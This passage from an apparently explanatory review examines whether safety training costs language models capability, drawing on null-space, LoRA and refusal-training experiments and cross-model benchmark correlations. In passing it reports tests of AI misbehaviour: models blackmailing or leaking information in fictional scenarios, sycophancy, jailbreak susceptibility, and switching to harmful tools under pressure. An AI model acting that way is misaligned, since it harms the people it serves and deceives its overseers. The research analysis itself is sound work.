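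*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to protect the model's internal outputs during safety training. The researchers run 1,000 examples of common sense, maths and code through the model and record the inputs to each layer. They then restrict safety updates to an approximate null space, meaning changes that have almost no effect on how the layer processes those inputs. They use an approximation because allowing only changes with no effect would usually leave too little room for training.

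*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a correction with far fewer numbers. Although LoRA doesn't explicitly avoid capability directions, Mou and colleagues found that the corrections it learned from 4,000 refusal examples were nearly at right angles to the original model's main directions. LoRA changed the parameters of most layers more than ordinary training did, but disturbed the model's processing of harmless requests less.

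The table gives some of the best and worst results. "Ordinary" means safety training without the protective method. In the low-rank rows, this is supervised fine-tuning on refusals. In the null-space rows, it is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The gradient rows combine the two. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics, and AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

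| Method | Model | Test | Before | Ordinary | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient projection | Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Gradient projection | Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Gradient projection | Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Null space | Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 75.4 | 62.6 | 76.4 |
| Null space | Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval | 96.2 | 93.6 | 93.2 |
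| Low rank | Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 45.8 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| Low rank | Mistral 7B | MMLU | 56.8 | 6.3 | 53.4 |

These methods prevent a lot of damage, but some of that damage came from crude training. Mistral's MMLU score collapsed after training on refusals alone, and Mou and colleagues read the outputs of such models and found that they often refused harmless requests. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* suggests that ordinary fine-tuning does so much harm partly because it adjusts the model on every word of a sample answer, although only a few words decide whether the answer is safe.

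The null-space results on Qwen2.5 7B are the most impressive. None of the seven capability scores fell by more than 0.05 points, while the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench dropped from 13.8% to 0.5%. On Llama 3, the largest loss was on AlpacaEval. Young cites this work as support and attributes its exceptions to overlap between safety and "math and coding", but GSM8K and the coding score both rose slightly.

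Some of the capability that LoRA preserves may reflect weaker safety training. Mou and colleagues found that Qwen complied with 0.05% of the requests in one jailbreak test after ordinary training, but 7.8% after training with LoRA. A fair comparison would bring both to the same compliance rate. Their Llama result is more convincing because the two rates were closer, at 0.05% and 0.45%. They also count any relative change below 2% as no loss, which could hide a small but real loss.

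LoRA did much worse in other experiments. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 with LoRA and then applying DPO cut its IFEval score from 67.3 to 16.8, far below the result of ordinary training. Mou and colleagues used different data and training stages, and didn't test on IFEval. Still, training a small correction evidently doesn't guarantee a small side effect. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tests a variant called SafeLoRA, which is meant to preserve safety while a model learns a new task. In two Llama models, it improved safety but lowered accuracy on the new task across all four datasets. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on one dataset, Science10k, it reduced both safety and accuracy.

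The null-space method also has a trade-off. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, the model kept more capability but became less safe. Young's theory predicts this, because protecting more directions raises τ and leaves less room for safety. The gradient method lengthened one training run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, so part of its gain in the training-step comparison is lost in the budget comparison.

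Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, doubt that safety has its own directions in a model's parameter space. In five Llama and Qwen models, they found the main directions in which alignment had changed the parameters. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on a mixture of maths problems and harmful answers, and removed those directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together, whereas harmfulness should have fallen much more if the directions had been specific to safety.

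This is a problem for attempts to filter out harmful changes and keep the useful ones. It is less of a problem for the methods above, which only need safety training to have some directions available outside the capability directions. In the 120° example, the directions overlap, but 87% of the safety gain can still be achieved without losing capability. Ponkshe and colleagues' measure of overlap also squares its terms, so, like Young's tax rate, it has the same value whether safety and capability conflict or help each other.

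Directions can also change during training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning that starts almost at right angles to safety-sensitive directions will curve into them. The proof concerns capability training that erodes safety, but safety training could curve into capability directions in the same way. When the gradient method was run without recomputing the general gradients, Qwen scored 1.5% instead of 3.4% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. Its MMLU score rose, however, so the evidence is mixed.

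The gradient and null-space methods protect only the capabilities their designers thought to include. Gradients from helpfulness data alone did little to protect SimpleQA scores, and gradients from truthfulness data alone did little to protect IFEval scores. The main experiments on all three methods used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model. All of these models had already been trained by their developers to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Llama 3, for example, complied with only 1.4% of the requests in one harmful set before Niu and colleagues began. The "before" scores therefore already reflected any capability lost in the developer's own safety training.

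### Can safety training raise capability?

Those who argue that the alignment tax can be negative point out that competing companies adopted RLHF mainly because it made models more useful. They also cite rewarding each step of a model's reasoning as well as the final answer, which could make the reasoning both more accurate and easier to check. They think such methods deserve priority because companies will adopt them to compete, whereas safety methods that reduce capability need regulation or goodwill to spread.

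One reply is that "useful" and "aligned" partly measure the same thing in a chatbot. A raw model that ignores a request is neither, so almost any training that makes it respond to requests will improve both. A second reply is that a technique can make a model more effective even though using it for safety slows the model slightly. For example, a model may act more effectively if it thinks through the consequences of an action first, but including the ethical consequences takes a little longer.

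The most general mathematical objection is that adding a requirement can never raise the best achievable score on the original goal. This rules out improvement only for a perfect optimizer. Real training stops well short of the best achievable model, so adding a requirement can lead to a model that scores higher on the original goal.

Young's formula shows how both sides can be right. If the safety and capability directions are 60° apart and the training budget B is 1, training for safety alone raises capability by 0.5, so the training-step comparison gives a negative tax. Using the same budget for capability alone would have raised it by 1, which leaves safety training with a shortfall of 0.5. In general, the shortfall is B(1 − cos α), where α is the angle between the two directions, and it is zero only when they coincide.

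The tax would be negative in this stronger sense only if safety research found improvements that capability research would have missed or found later. RLHF may have been one, though nobody can check what would have happened without safety research. Even then, safe systems wouldn't necessarily be easier to build than unsafe ones, because a careless developer can adopt only the safety methods that raise capability.

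## Comparisons across different models

Researchers can compare published safety and capability scores across many models without training any. But the models differ in size, age, training data, the earlier models they were built from, and the resources used to develop them.

Most of these comparisons use Spearman's rank correlation. A researcher ranks the models on each of two tests and correlates the ranks. The result is +1 if the two rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

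### One factor behind most scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks in its database. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests. It was still 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, so a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at coding too.

Some of these pairs share as few as five models. One benchmark also has results for models ranging from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

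Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. This sum, called the first component, accounted for about half of the variance, and its weights were all positive. It is commonly used to measure the general capability factor.

The post offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. If safety training damaged a single deep ability, scores would fall across all these tasks, so almost any good benchmark could detect the damage. But safety training could weaken one of several separate abilities and leave the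 general factor almost unchanged.

A dominant general factor is not evidence that models gain safety without losing capability. In the most unequal of the invented populations used to illustrate the Y model, each unit of safety reduced capability by one unit, yet the two traits had a correlation of +0.60. If those traits were standardized, their first principal component would have positive weights on both and explain 80% of the variance.

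### Why the second component has minus signs

The second component is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most after the first component is removed. In Epoch AI's data, it has positive weights on tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and negative weights on tests of vision and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

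The minus signs follow from the method, so they don't by themselves show that training a model to be a better agent damages its vision and mathematics. The two sets of weights must be at right angles, which means that if we multiply each benchmark's two weights together and add up the products, the total must be zero. When every weight in the first component is positive, the second must therefore have both positive and negative weights.

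In a hypothetical example, a model scores 60 on both coding and mathematics. One developer improves it to 80 on both. Another starts from the same model and works only on coding, which rises to 80 while mathematics stays at 60. Neither developer lowered a score. Across the three models, the first component is the sum of the two scores, and the second is coding minus mathematics, on which the coding specialist ranks highest. The weights in both components would have the same signs if the specialist's mathematics score had fallen to 50.

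Epoch AI interprets the component as a sign that Anthropic focused on coding agents and that this work did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Even this interpretation is tentative, because the component was barely larger than one from random data of the same shape. None of the benchmarks with large weights in the component measures safety.

### Safety tests that follow capability

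In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues used the general factor to check what safety benchmarks measure. They ran a principal component analysis on 12 capability benchmarks, separately for 26 chat models and 27 base models. The first component accounted for 71% of the variance among chat models and 78% among base models. They used each model's position on this component as its capability score, then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark.

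The table gives some results for chat models. A higher safety score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a judge prefers | +0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | +0.33 |
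| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely followed capability. A developer could raise those scores by training a larger model and then advertise the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models, such as Llama 3 70B, are far behind current ones, and one of its "safety" benchmarks, the science test GPQA, is now used as an ordinary measure of capability.

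Two of the negative correlations have explanations other than a trade-off between safety and capability. More capable models were more sycophantic, but safety training is unlikely to be the cause, because the correlation was almost the same (−0.66) among base models, which have not been through safety training. On the hazardous knowledge test, a negative correlation is almost inevitable, because models that do better on biology questions will usually do better on questions about dangerous biology.

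### An apparent trade-off that disappeared

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four safety benchmarks for agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether they acted unsafely. Another, AgentHarm, gives the model harmful tasks and measures how much of each it completes.

Across 18 models, the audit found almost no relationship between how much of the harmful work on AgentHarm a model completed and how well it recognised harmless records on R-Judge (correlation +0.02). With only seven models, there had appeared to be a trade-off, as those that completed less of the harmful work were worse at recognising harmless records (correlation −0.64).

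Seven models are too few to establish a correlation. Two unrelated rankings of seven items will have a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.64 about one time in seven. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation across all 18 was also unstable, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer they left out.

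Adding models also changed other correlations. In the table, "knowledge" is the average of standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA. The blackmail test puts models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information.

| Pair of measures | Smaller set | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising harmless records and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18 models) |
| MMLU and recognising harmless records | +0.85 (9 models) | +0.16 (20 models) |
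| Knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Knowledge and resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

A researcher could have reported that more capable models are less safe if they had stopped at 21 models and used the blackmail test, or that they are safer if they had used 41 models and the jailbreak test. On both tests, the change in results between the two sets of models could have been due to chance, so the audit doesn't show that newer models follow a different pattern.

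### Whether failure counts as safe

A model can avoid doing harm because it refuses or because it isn't competent enough to succeed. AgentHarm's main score treats these alike, so a failed attempt at a harmful task counts as safe. The safest of the 18 models by this measure was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest. On another of the audit's benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid response to only 116 of 300 items, so some of its apparent safety may be incompetence. This kind of scoring lowers the correlation between safety and capability and can suggest a trade-off that doesn't exist.

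The opposite rule, which counts an answer as safe only if it also works, is equally misleading. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to write plans for robots. One instruction was to put down a knife with a child nearby. Leaving it on the table would achieve the goal but be dangerous, so the safe plan was to shut it in a drawer. Because the study scored safety by this rule, a poor planner scored close to zero even if its plans avoided every danger.

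Zhang and colleagues measured feasibility, the share of plans that work, separately from safety intention, the share that avoid danger whether or not they work. They compared 18 open models, whose parameters are public, ranging in size from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. For each tenfold increase in size, feasibility rose by 26.8 percentage points, the share of plans that both worked and avoided danger rose by 12.0 points, and safety intention rose by only 4.5 points.

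Multiplying feasibility by safety intention roughly gives the share of plans that are both workable and safe. From Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 405B, feasibility rose from 0.5% to 52.5% and safety intention from 41.4% to 52.0%, so the product rose from 0.2% to 27%. If safety intention hadn't improved, the product would still have reached 22%. The larger model looks much safer mainly because more of its plans can be executed.

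The product fits all 23 models almost perfectly, but only models whose plans work sometimes but not always test the formula. A model whose plans never work has no safe ones, and if a model's plans always work, its safe share equals its safety intention. Three proprietary reasoning models, including GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, stood apart with safety intention of 71–81%. Their developers don't publish enough about their training to explain why.

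In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to keep competence from affecting the measurement. Each task gives the model a safe tool and a harmful tool that would do the same job. The safe tool keeps returning errors, while messages put the model under increasing pressure to finish. How often models switched to the harmful tool was only weakly correlated with their capability, at about 0.10, as measured by ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This is better evidence than AgentHarm provides on whether capable models behave more safely, but it still comes from comparing finished models that differ in much more than safety training.

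### Reasoning and truthfulness in base models

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compares reasoning, measured by HellaSwag, with truthfulness, measured by TruthfulQA, in 63 base models from 16 families. It reports a trade-off in the Pythia family, where the Pearson correlation between the two scores was −0.989 across eight model sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Among large models from several other families, the correlation was above +0.78.

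Amin describes a turning point in model size below which gains in reasoning come with losses in truthfulness, and calls the range below it the "alignment tax" regime. The estimated turning point ranges from 0.12 billion parameters in the OPT family to 7 billion in Falcon. The Phi and Qwen3 families, which Amin says were trained on carefully selected data, showed no such tradeoff at any size tested.

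The Pythia models differ mainly in size, so these results show whether pretraining a larger model improves one score and lowers another. They can't measure the cost of safety training, because these are base models, which haven't had any. They could help explain what safety training later has to correct.

The negative relationship may be specific to TruthfulQA rather than true of truthfulness in general. Only pairs of tests that included TruthfulQA showed it, while scores on reasoning, common sense and knowledge rose together at nearly every model size. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. As models grow, they may first learn those misconceptions better, then learn to avoid them at much larger sizes. Amin acknowledges that earlier researchers had documented truthfulness falling and then recovering as models grow.

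The correlation of −0.989 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because any two scores that change steadily with model size will have a correlation near +1 or −1, whatever makes them change. A correlation this strong across all eight Pythia models, including two above the family's estimated turning point of 3.5 billion parameters, leaves little room for a reversal within the family. The uncertainty range for the turning point extends to 13.4 billion parameters, beyond the largest Pythia model.

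Amin then divides both scores by the model's width, the number of dimensions in its representations. Pythia's correlation changes from −0.989 to +0.963, and the correlations in four other families also become positive. Amin takes this as evidence that narrow models have too little room in their output layer to express both abilities. But dividing two scores by the same growing number can by itself make their correlation positive, as an example with four invented models shows.

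| Relative width | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Reasoning ÷ width | Truthfulness ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 26 | 30 | 26 |
| 2 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 50 | 24 | 12.5 | 6 |
| 8 | 60 | 23 | 7.5 | 2.9 |

The original truthfulness and reasoning scores have a correlation of −1. Dividing both by width changes the correlation to +0.99. Width grows eightfold while reasoning only doubles, so both divided scores fall together. In these same models, truthfulness itself still falls as reasoning rises.

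Amin concedes that this kind of division can create a spurious positive correlation, and cites separate evidence from inside the Pythia models. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the internal representations of reasoning and truthfulness become less alike at the output layer, and a wider output layer makes them more alike again. But in the 410-million-parameter model, which is also below the turning point, the output layer makes them more alike, so a narrow output layer doesn't explain the conflict well.

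Amin also reports a correlation of +0.72 between scores on a coding benchmark and a test of science questions, among 34 recent models from 10 developers. Neither measures safety, so the correlation is not evidence about whether safety and capability rise together.

### Adjusting for general capability

One way to make models more comparable is to test whether safer models do worse on some task than their general capability would predict. The researcher ranks the models on safety, on the task and on general capability, then uses separate regressions to predict each model's safety rank and task rank from its capability rank. The differences between the actual and predicted ranks are called residuals. The researcher then correlates the safety residuals with the task residuals.

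Wang and colleagues compared models on τ²-bench, which measures how many multi-step retail tasks an agent completes. Knowledge correlated with success at +0.60. After they adjusted for knowledge, AgentHarm safety correlated with success at −0.23, but no safety benchmark's relationship with success was distinguishable from zero.

The study's result is weak evidence against a trade-off because it covered only 18 models. With that sample, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.62, but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4. The uncertainty range for the AgentHarm correlation ran from −0.79 to +0.23, which includes both a strong trade-off and a mild benefit.

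If safety training lowers general capability, adjusting for general capability removes the loss that the researcher wants to find, even in a larger sample. Suppose two developers in the Y model have budgets of 100 and 110. Both produce models with 80 units of capability, but the first model has 20 units of safety and the second has 30. At equal capability, the extra 10 units of safety seem to take nothing away from capability. But the developer with the larger budget could have reached 90 units of capability by keeping safety at 20.

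Adjusting for a general score can also create apparent trade-offs. When the general score is the average of the tests under study, each model's deviations from that average must add up to zero. With two tests, the deviations have a correlation of exactly −1. With five tests whose deviations vary equally, the average correlation is −0.25. The minus signs in Claudiness arise in a similar way. Excluding the tests under study from the general score avoids this problem.

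Model size is safer to adjust for because the developer fixes it before safety training begins. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) removed the variation that parameter count could predict from scores on 19 language and reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. A related analysis replaced a factor model in which one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance with one in which two large factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Some of what looks like general capability therefore reflects differences in model size.

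But size is only part of acquisition, because developers with models of the same size can differ greatly in data and skill. In the Y model, even a measure that captures 80% of the variation in resources can leave a real trade-off almost invisible.

### Comparing models within a family

Another approach is to compare only models from the same developer, which are likely to share data, methods and staff. Wang and colleagues did this for six developers.

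| Developer | Knowledge and resisting jailbreaks | Knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |

These results are not enough to conclude that Anthropic and OpenAI have escaped a trade-off that Mistral still faces. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings will be exact opposites one time in 24. The result can also depend on the safety test, since more knowledgeable Qwen models did worse on one test and better on the other.

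Comparing models within a family doesn't hold resources fixed either. Developers deliberately make models of different sizes, and their newer models are usually trained on better data. Pythia is an extreme case because its models were designed to differ in size.

This approach can even hide a trade-off that a wider comparison would reveal. Suppose a developer always gives 80% of its resources to capability and 20% to safety, and trains three models with budgets of 50, 100 and 150. Their capability is 40, 80 and 120, and their safety is 10, 20 and 30. The correlation is +1, even though every unit of safety displaces a unit of capability for a given budget. If company policy decides the split, the variation that could reveal the trade-off is between companies, and a comparison within one company excludes it.

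### Treating related models as relatives

It is a mistake to pool models from several developers and count each as an independent case. Suppose one developer has ten models that are all capable and safe, and another has ten that are neither. A researcher who plots all 20 will find a strong positive correlation between capability and safety. But the correlation comes from a single difference between two companies, which has many possible causes.

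Biologists comparing species and linguists comparing languages have the same problem, because relatives inherit many of their traits from a common ancestor. One remedy is to select a few cases that are as unrelated as possible. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) argues that this discards most of the data and still doesn't make the cases fully independent.

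A simple alternative for language models is to resample whole developers. The researcher builds many artificial datasets by drawing developers at random, each with all its models, and recalculates the correlation for each one. Wang and colleagues used this method to check their strongest adjusted result, a correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm safety and jailbreak resistance. The range was +0.17 to +0.97, so the relation is probably positive but could be weak or very strong. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation provides little evidence about capability.

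Statisticians can also give each language family its own baseline. According to *Computational Typology* (2025), this captures only part of how languages are related, because it ignores the structure inside each family. For language models, a baseline for each developer would treat two versions of the same base model as no more closely related than two models the company built separately, years apart.

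Phylogenetic methods use the whole family tree. In one version, the researcher first compares pairs of close relatives on each trait. Any difference between two models made from the same base model arose after they split, so their shared history can't account for it. The researcher then does the same for earlier splits in the tree and correlates the differences instead of the raw scores. *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021) uses a correlation that corrects for ancestry to look for trade-offs between the roles of different sounds in languages. It repeats the test on 1,000 likely trees because the true family tree is uncertain.

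Researchers can use language models' outputs to estimate how closely the models are related. *PhyloLM* (2024) treats each prompt as a gene and the first few characters of a model's continuation as a variant of that gene. Models with similar variants count as close relatives. These distances predicted about 48% of the variance in benchmark scores between models, so treating related models as independent could make a result look far more certain than it is.

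The right tree is hard to find and may not exist. A developer can train a model on text from several older models, including a competitor's, so lines of descent can merge as well as split. The choice of distance measure also matters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared *PhyloLM* with another output-based measure, and the two ranked pairs of models differently. Safety training also changes a model's outputs, so it could make two close relatives look more distant than they are.

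Even with a perfect family tree of the models, researchers could correct only for shared history, not for better data or more work after two models split.

### What these comparisons can settle

Comparisons across models can refute the claim that a model at a given level of capability has to be unsafe, by showing that similarly capable models behave very differently. In Wang and colleagues' larger set, o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar knowledge scores but avoided blackmail and leaks in 99%, 70% and 19% of decisions, respectively. The five best planners in the robot study all produced workable plans on more than 90% of tasks, but the share of those plans that were safe ranged from 48% to 81%.

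But these comparisons don't show how capable o3-mini would have been without its safety training. DeepSeek-V3 can't serve as that baseline because its developer, data and design are all different. Across models, safety and capability could be correlated positively, negatively or not at all, regardless of how safety training affects capability.

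## Experiments that test one model before and after safety training

Comparing a copy of a model saved before safety training with the same model afterward is a more direct test than comparing finished models. Biologists worked out the logic of such tests in studies of birds' nests.

*Relation of fitness of female Great Tits to clutch size* (Orell and Ojanen, 1986) used records from northern Finland from 1969 to 1985 and found that females survived about equally well however many eggs they laid. Perhaps laying more eggs does little to reduce survival, or perhaps differences in resources hid the reduction, as in the Y model.

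An experimenter can separate these explanations by moving eggs or chicks between nests. Perrins and Moss enlarged and reduced the broods of great tits in a 1975 study, and many biologists have done the same since. Because the experimenter chooses which birds get extra young, those birds have no more food on average than the others. Enlarging a brood usually slows the chicks' growth, an effect that comparisons of natural nests can hide, but it doesn't always reduce the number of young that survive to breed.

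Visser and Lessells (2001), in *The costs of egg production and incubation in great tits (Parus major)*, enlarged broods in three ways. Some females laid and incubated extra eggs, some only incubated them, and some received extra chicks. All three groups had larger broods to raise, so differences between them show the added burden of laying and incubating the extra eggs. Safety training also changes several things at once. It trains the model to refuse requests, may expose it to an unfamiliar writing style, and adds to the total amount of training. Any of these could lower the model's scores.

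### Refusal training on reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on reasoning models. Its main model, s1.1-32B, began as an ordinary Qwen chat model and learned to reason at length from worked examples. That earlier training had made it much better at hard problems and much more willing to answer harmful requests.

Huang and colleagues then trained copies of s1.1-32B on 1,000 refusals for five passes, using two datasets. In DirectRefusal, the same short piece of reasoning comes before every refusal. The other dataset was a sample from SafeChain, in which a different model reasons at length before answering. They tested capability on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH-500. To test safety, they gave each model 1,000 requests from the BeaverTails collection and used a classifier to judge the answers. All figures are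 percentages.

| s1.1-32B | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

After DirectRefusal, the model did worse on all three tests than it had before it learned to reason. Refusing to help with a crime has little to do with solving equations, so the 43-point drop on MATH-500 suggests the training changed the model more crudely than just teaching it when to refuse.

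They repeated the GPQA and BeaverTails tests on two other reasoning models. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Model | Safety data | GPQA accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | −23.2 | −59.6 |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | −7.1 | −29.6 |
| DeepSeek-32B | DirectRefusal | −15.2 | −44.4 |
| DeepSeek-32B | SafeChain | −1.0 | −8.6 |
| LIMO-32B | DirectRefusal | −14.6 | −28.3 |
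| LIMO-32B | SafeChain | −8.1 | +1.0 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" when safety training follows reasoning training. The last row doesn't fit that conclusion, because LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA after SafeChain training and became no safer. Some of the losses in the other rows may therefore also have nothing to do with safety.

### A contrary result

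*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported almost no loss of capability. To build the dataset, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model answer 50,000 requests five times each. They kept a request only if a safety classifier approved all five answers, then picked one of the five at random. This left 40,000 examples, more than half of them harmless requests.

They trained two smaller DeepSeek models on these examples. For comparison, they also trained both models on answers to the same requests by GPT-3.5, an older model that doesn't reason at length. The table gives some of the results, including those on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

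| Model and training | MATH-500 | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | Safe answers on StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 83.4 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 36.4 |
| 7B, GPT-3.5 answers | 79.4 | 62.2 | 14.5 | 95.2 |
| 7B, SafeChain | 83.6 | 63.4 | 39.6 | 53.4 |
| 8B, before | 86.6 | 45.1 | 40.4 | 46.6 |
| 8B, GPT-3.5 answers | 70.0 | 51.2 | 17.4 | 98.1 |
| 8B, SafeChain | 83.2 | 54.9 | 40.5 | 62.3 |

After SafeChain training, the 8B model lost 3.4 points on MATH-500 and the 7B model solved two fewer of the 30 AIME problems. These losses are small, but Jiang and colleagues are slightly too generous when they say that SafeChain preserved performance on all six of their capability tests.

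The gains are harder to believe. On HumanEval, the 7B model improved by more than 20 points after training on either dataset, even though the GPT-3.5 answers sharply lowered its score on the other programming test. Its starting score of 39.0% also looks wrong, because Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured 89.6% for the same model on the same test in *SAVeR²*. Jiang and colleagues penalised repetition in the coding tests and always took the model's most likely next word. The extra training may just have helped the model cope with those settings.

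The two teams disagree partly because they used SafeChain differently. Huang and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples, all harmful requests, going through them five times with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) five times as high as the one Jiang and colleagues used. Jiang and colleagues went through all 40,000 examples twice. The full dataset includes harmless requests with long, reasoned answers, which also give the model practice at reasoning and could offset damage from the refusals. The teams also trained different models. Huang and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek-32B lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain text.

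*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) included SafeChain training among its comparisons on seven models. Average reasoning accuracy fell by 5.1 points in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and rose by 2.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter one. But the larger model's share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT also rose, from 4.5% to 39.0%. The same dataset can evidently make one model safer and another more dangerous, so a loss of accuracy after SafeChain training is hard to interpret without the safety scores.

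### How much of the loss comes from wording

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* tests whether unfamiliar text causes the damage. The researchers had s1.1-7B, a smaller model from the same family as Huang and colleagues' main model, restate each safety answer and its reasoning in its own words. They kept the original text wherever the new version was too long or contained comments about the rewriting task. They trained one copy of the model on the original dataset and another on the rewritten one, with the same settings.

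Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of requests on three safety tests. The table gives the same averages after training on each of three datasets.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe answers, original wording | Safe answers, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
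| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Training on DirectRefusal cut the MATH-500 score from 81.4% to 10.2%, but training on the rewritten version cut it only to 65.6%. Rewriting may have helped by adding variety as well as by making the text familiar, because the original repeats one piece of reasoning in every example, and restating it separately each time would have varied the wording.

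R1-ACT gives the cleanest comparison because the two versions of the training examples produced equally safe models. With the original wording, the model lost 36.7 points of reasoning accuracy. Rewriting the examples avoided 21.2 points of that loss, so more than half of it came from how they were written. The other 15.5 points could come from the safety content itself, from wording that was still unfamiliar to the model, or from five rounds of training on almost any narrow dataset.

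The paper also finds that a trained model's accuracy on MATH-500 falls as its answers become less similar to the original model's. This is weak evidence that unfamiliar text causes the loss, because a model that has stopped solving problems will write different answers whatever made it stop.

Lee and colleagues provide better support. They had Qwen3-1.7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model each generate safety data, then trained each model on the other's data. Both models got worse at reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points, compared with 0.5 when trained on its own data. The DeepSeek model was the weaker reasoner, so its data may have contained poorer reasoning that Qwen learned. But the DeepSeek model also lost accuracy after training on the stronger Qwen model's data, so learning from a weaker model can't fully explain the losses.

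### Two methods with smaller losses

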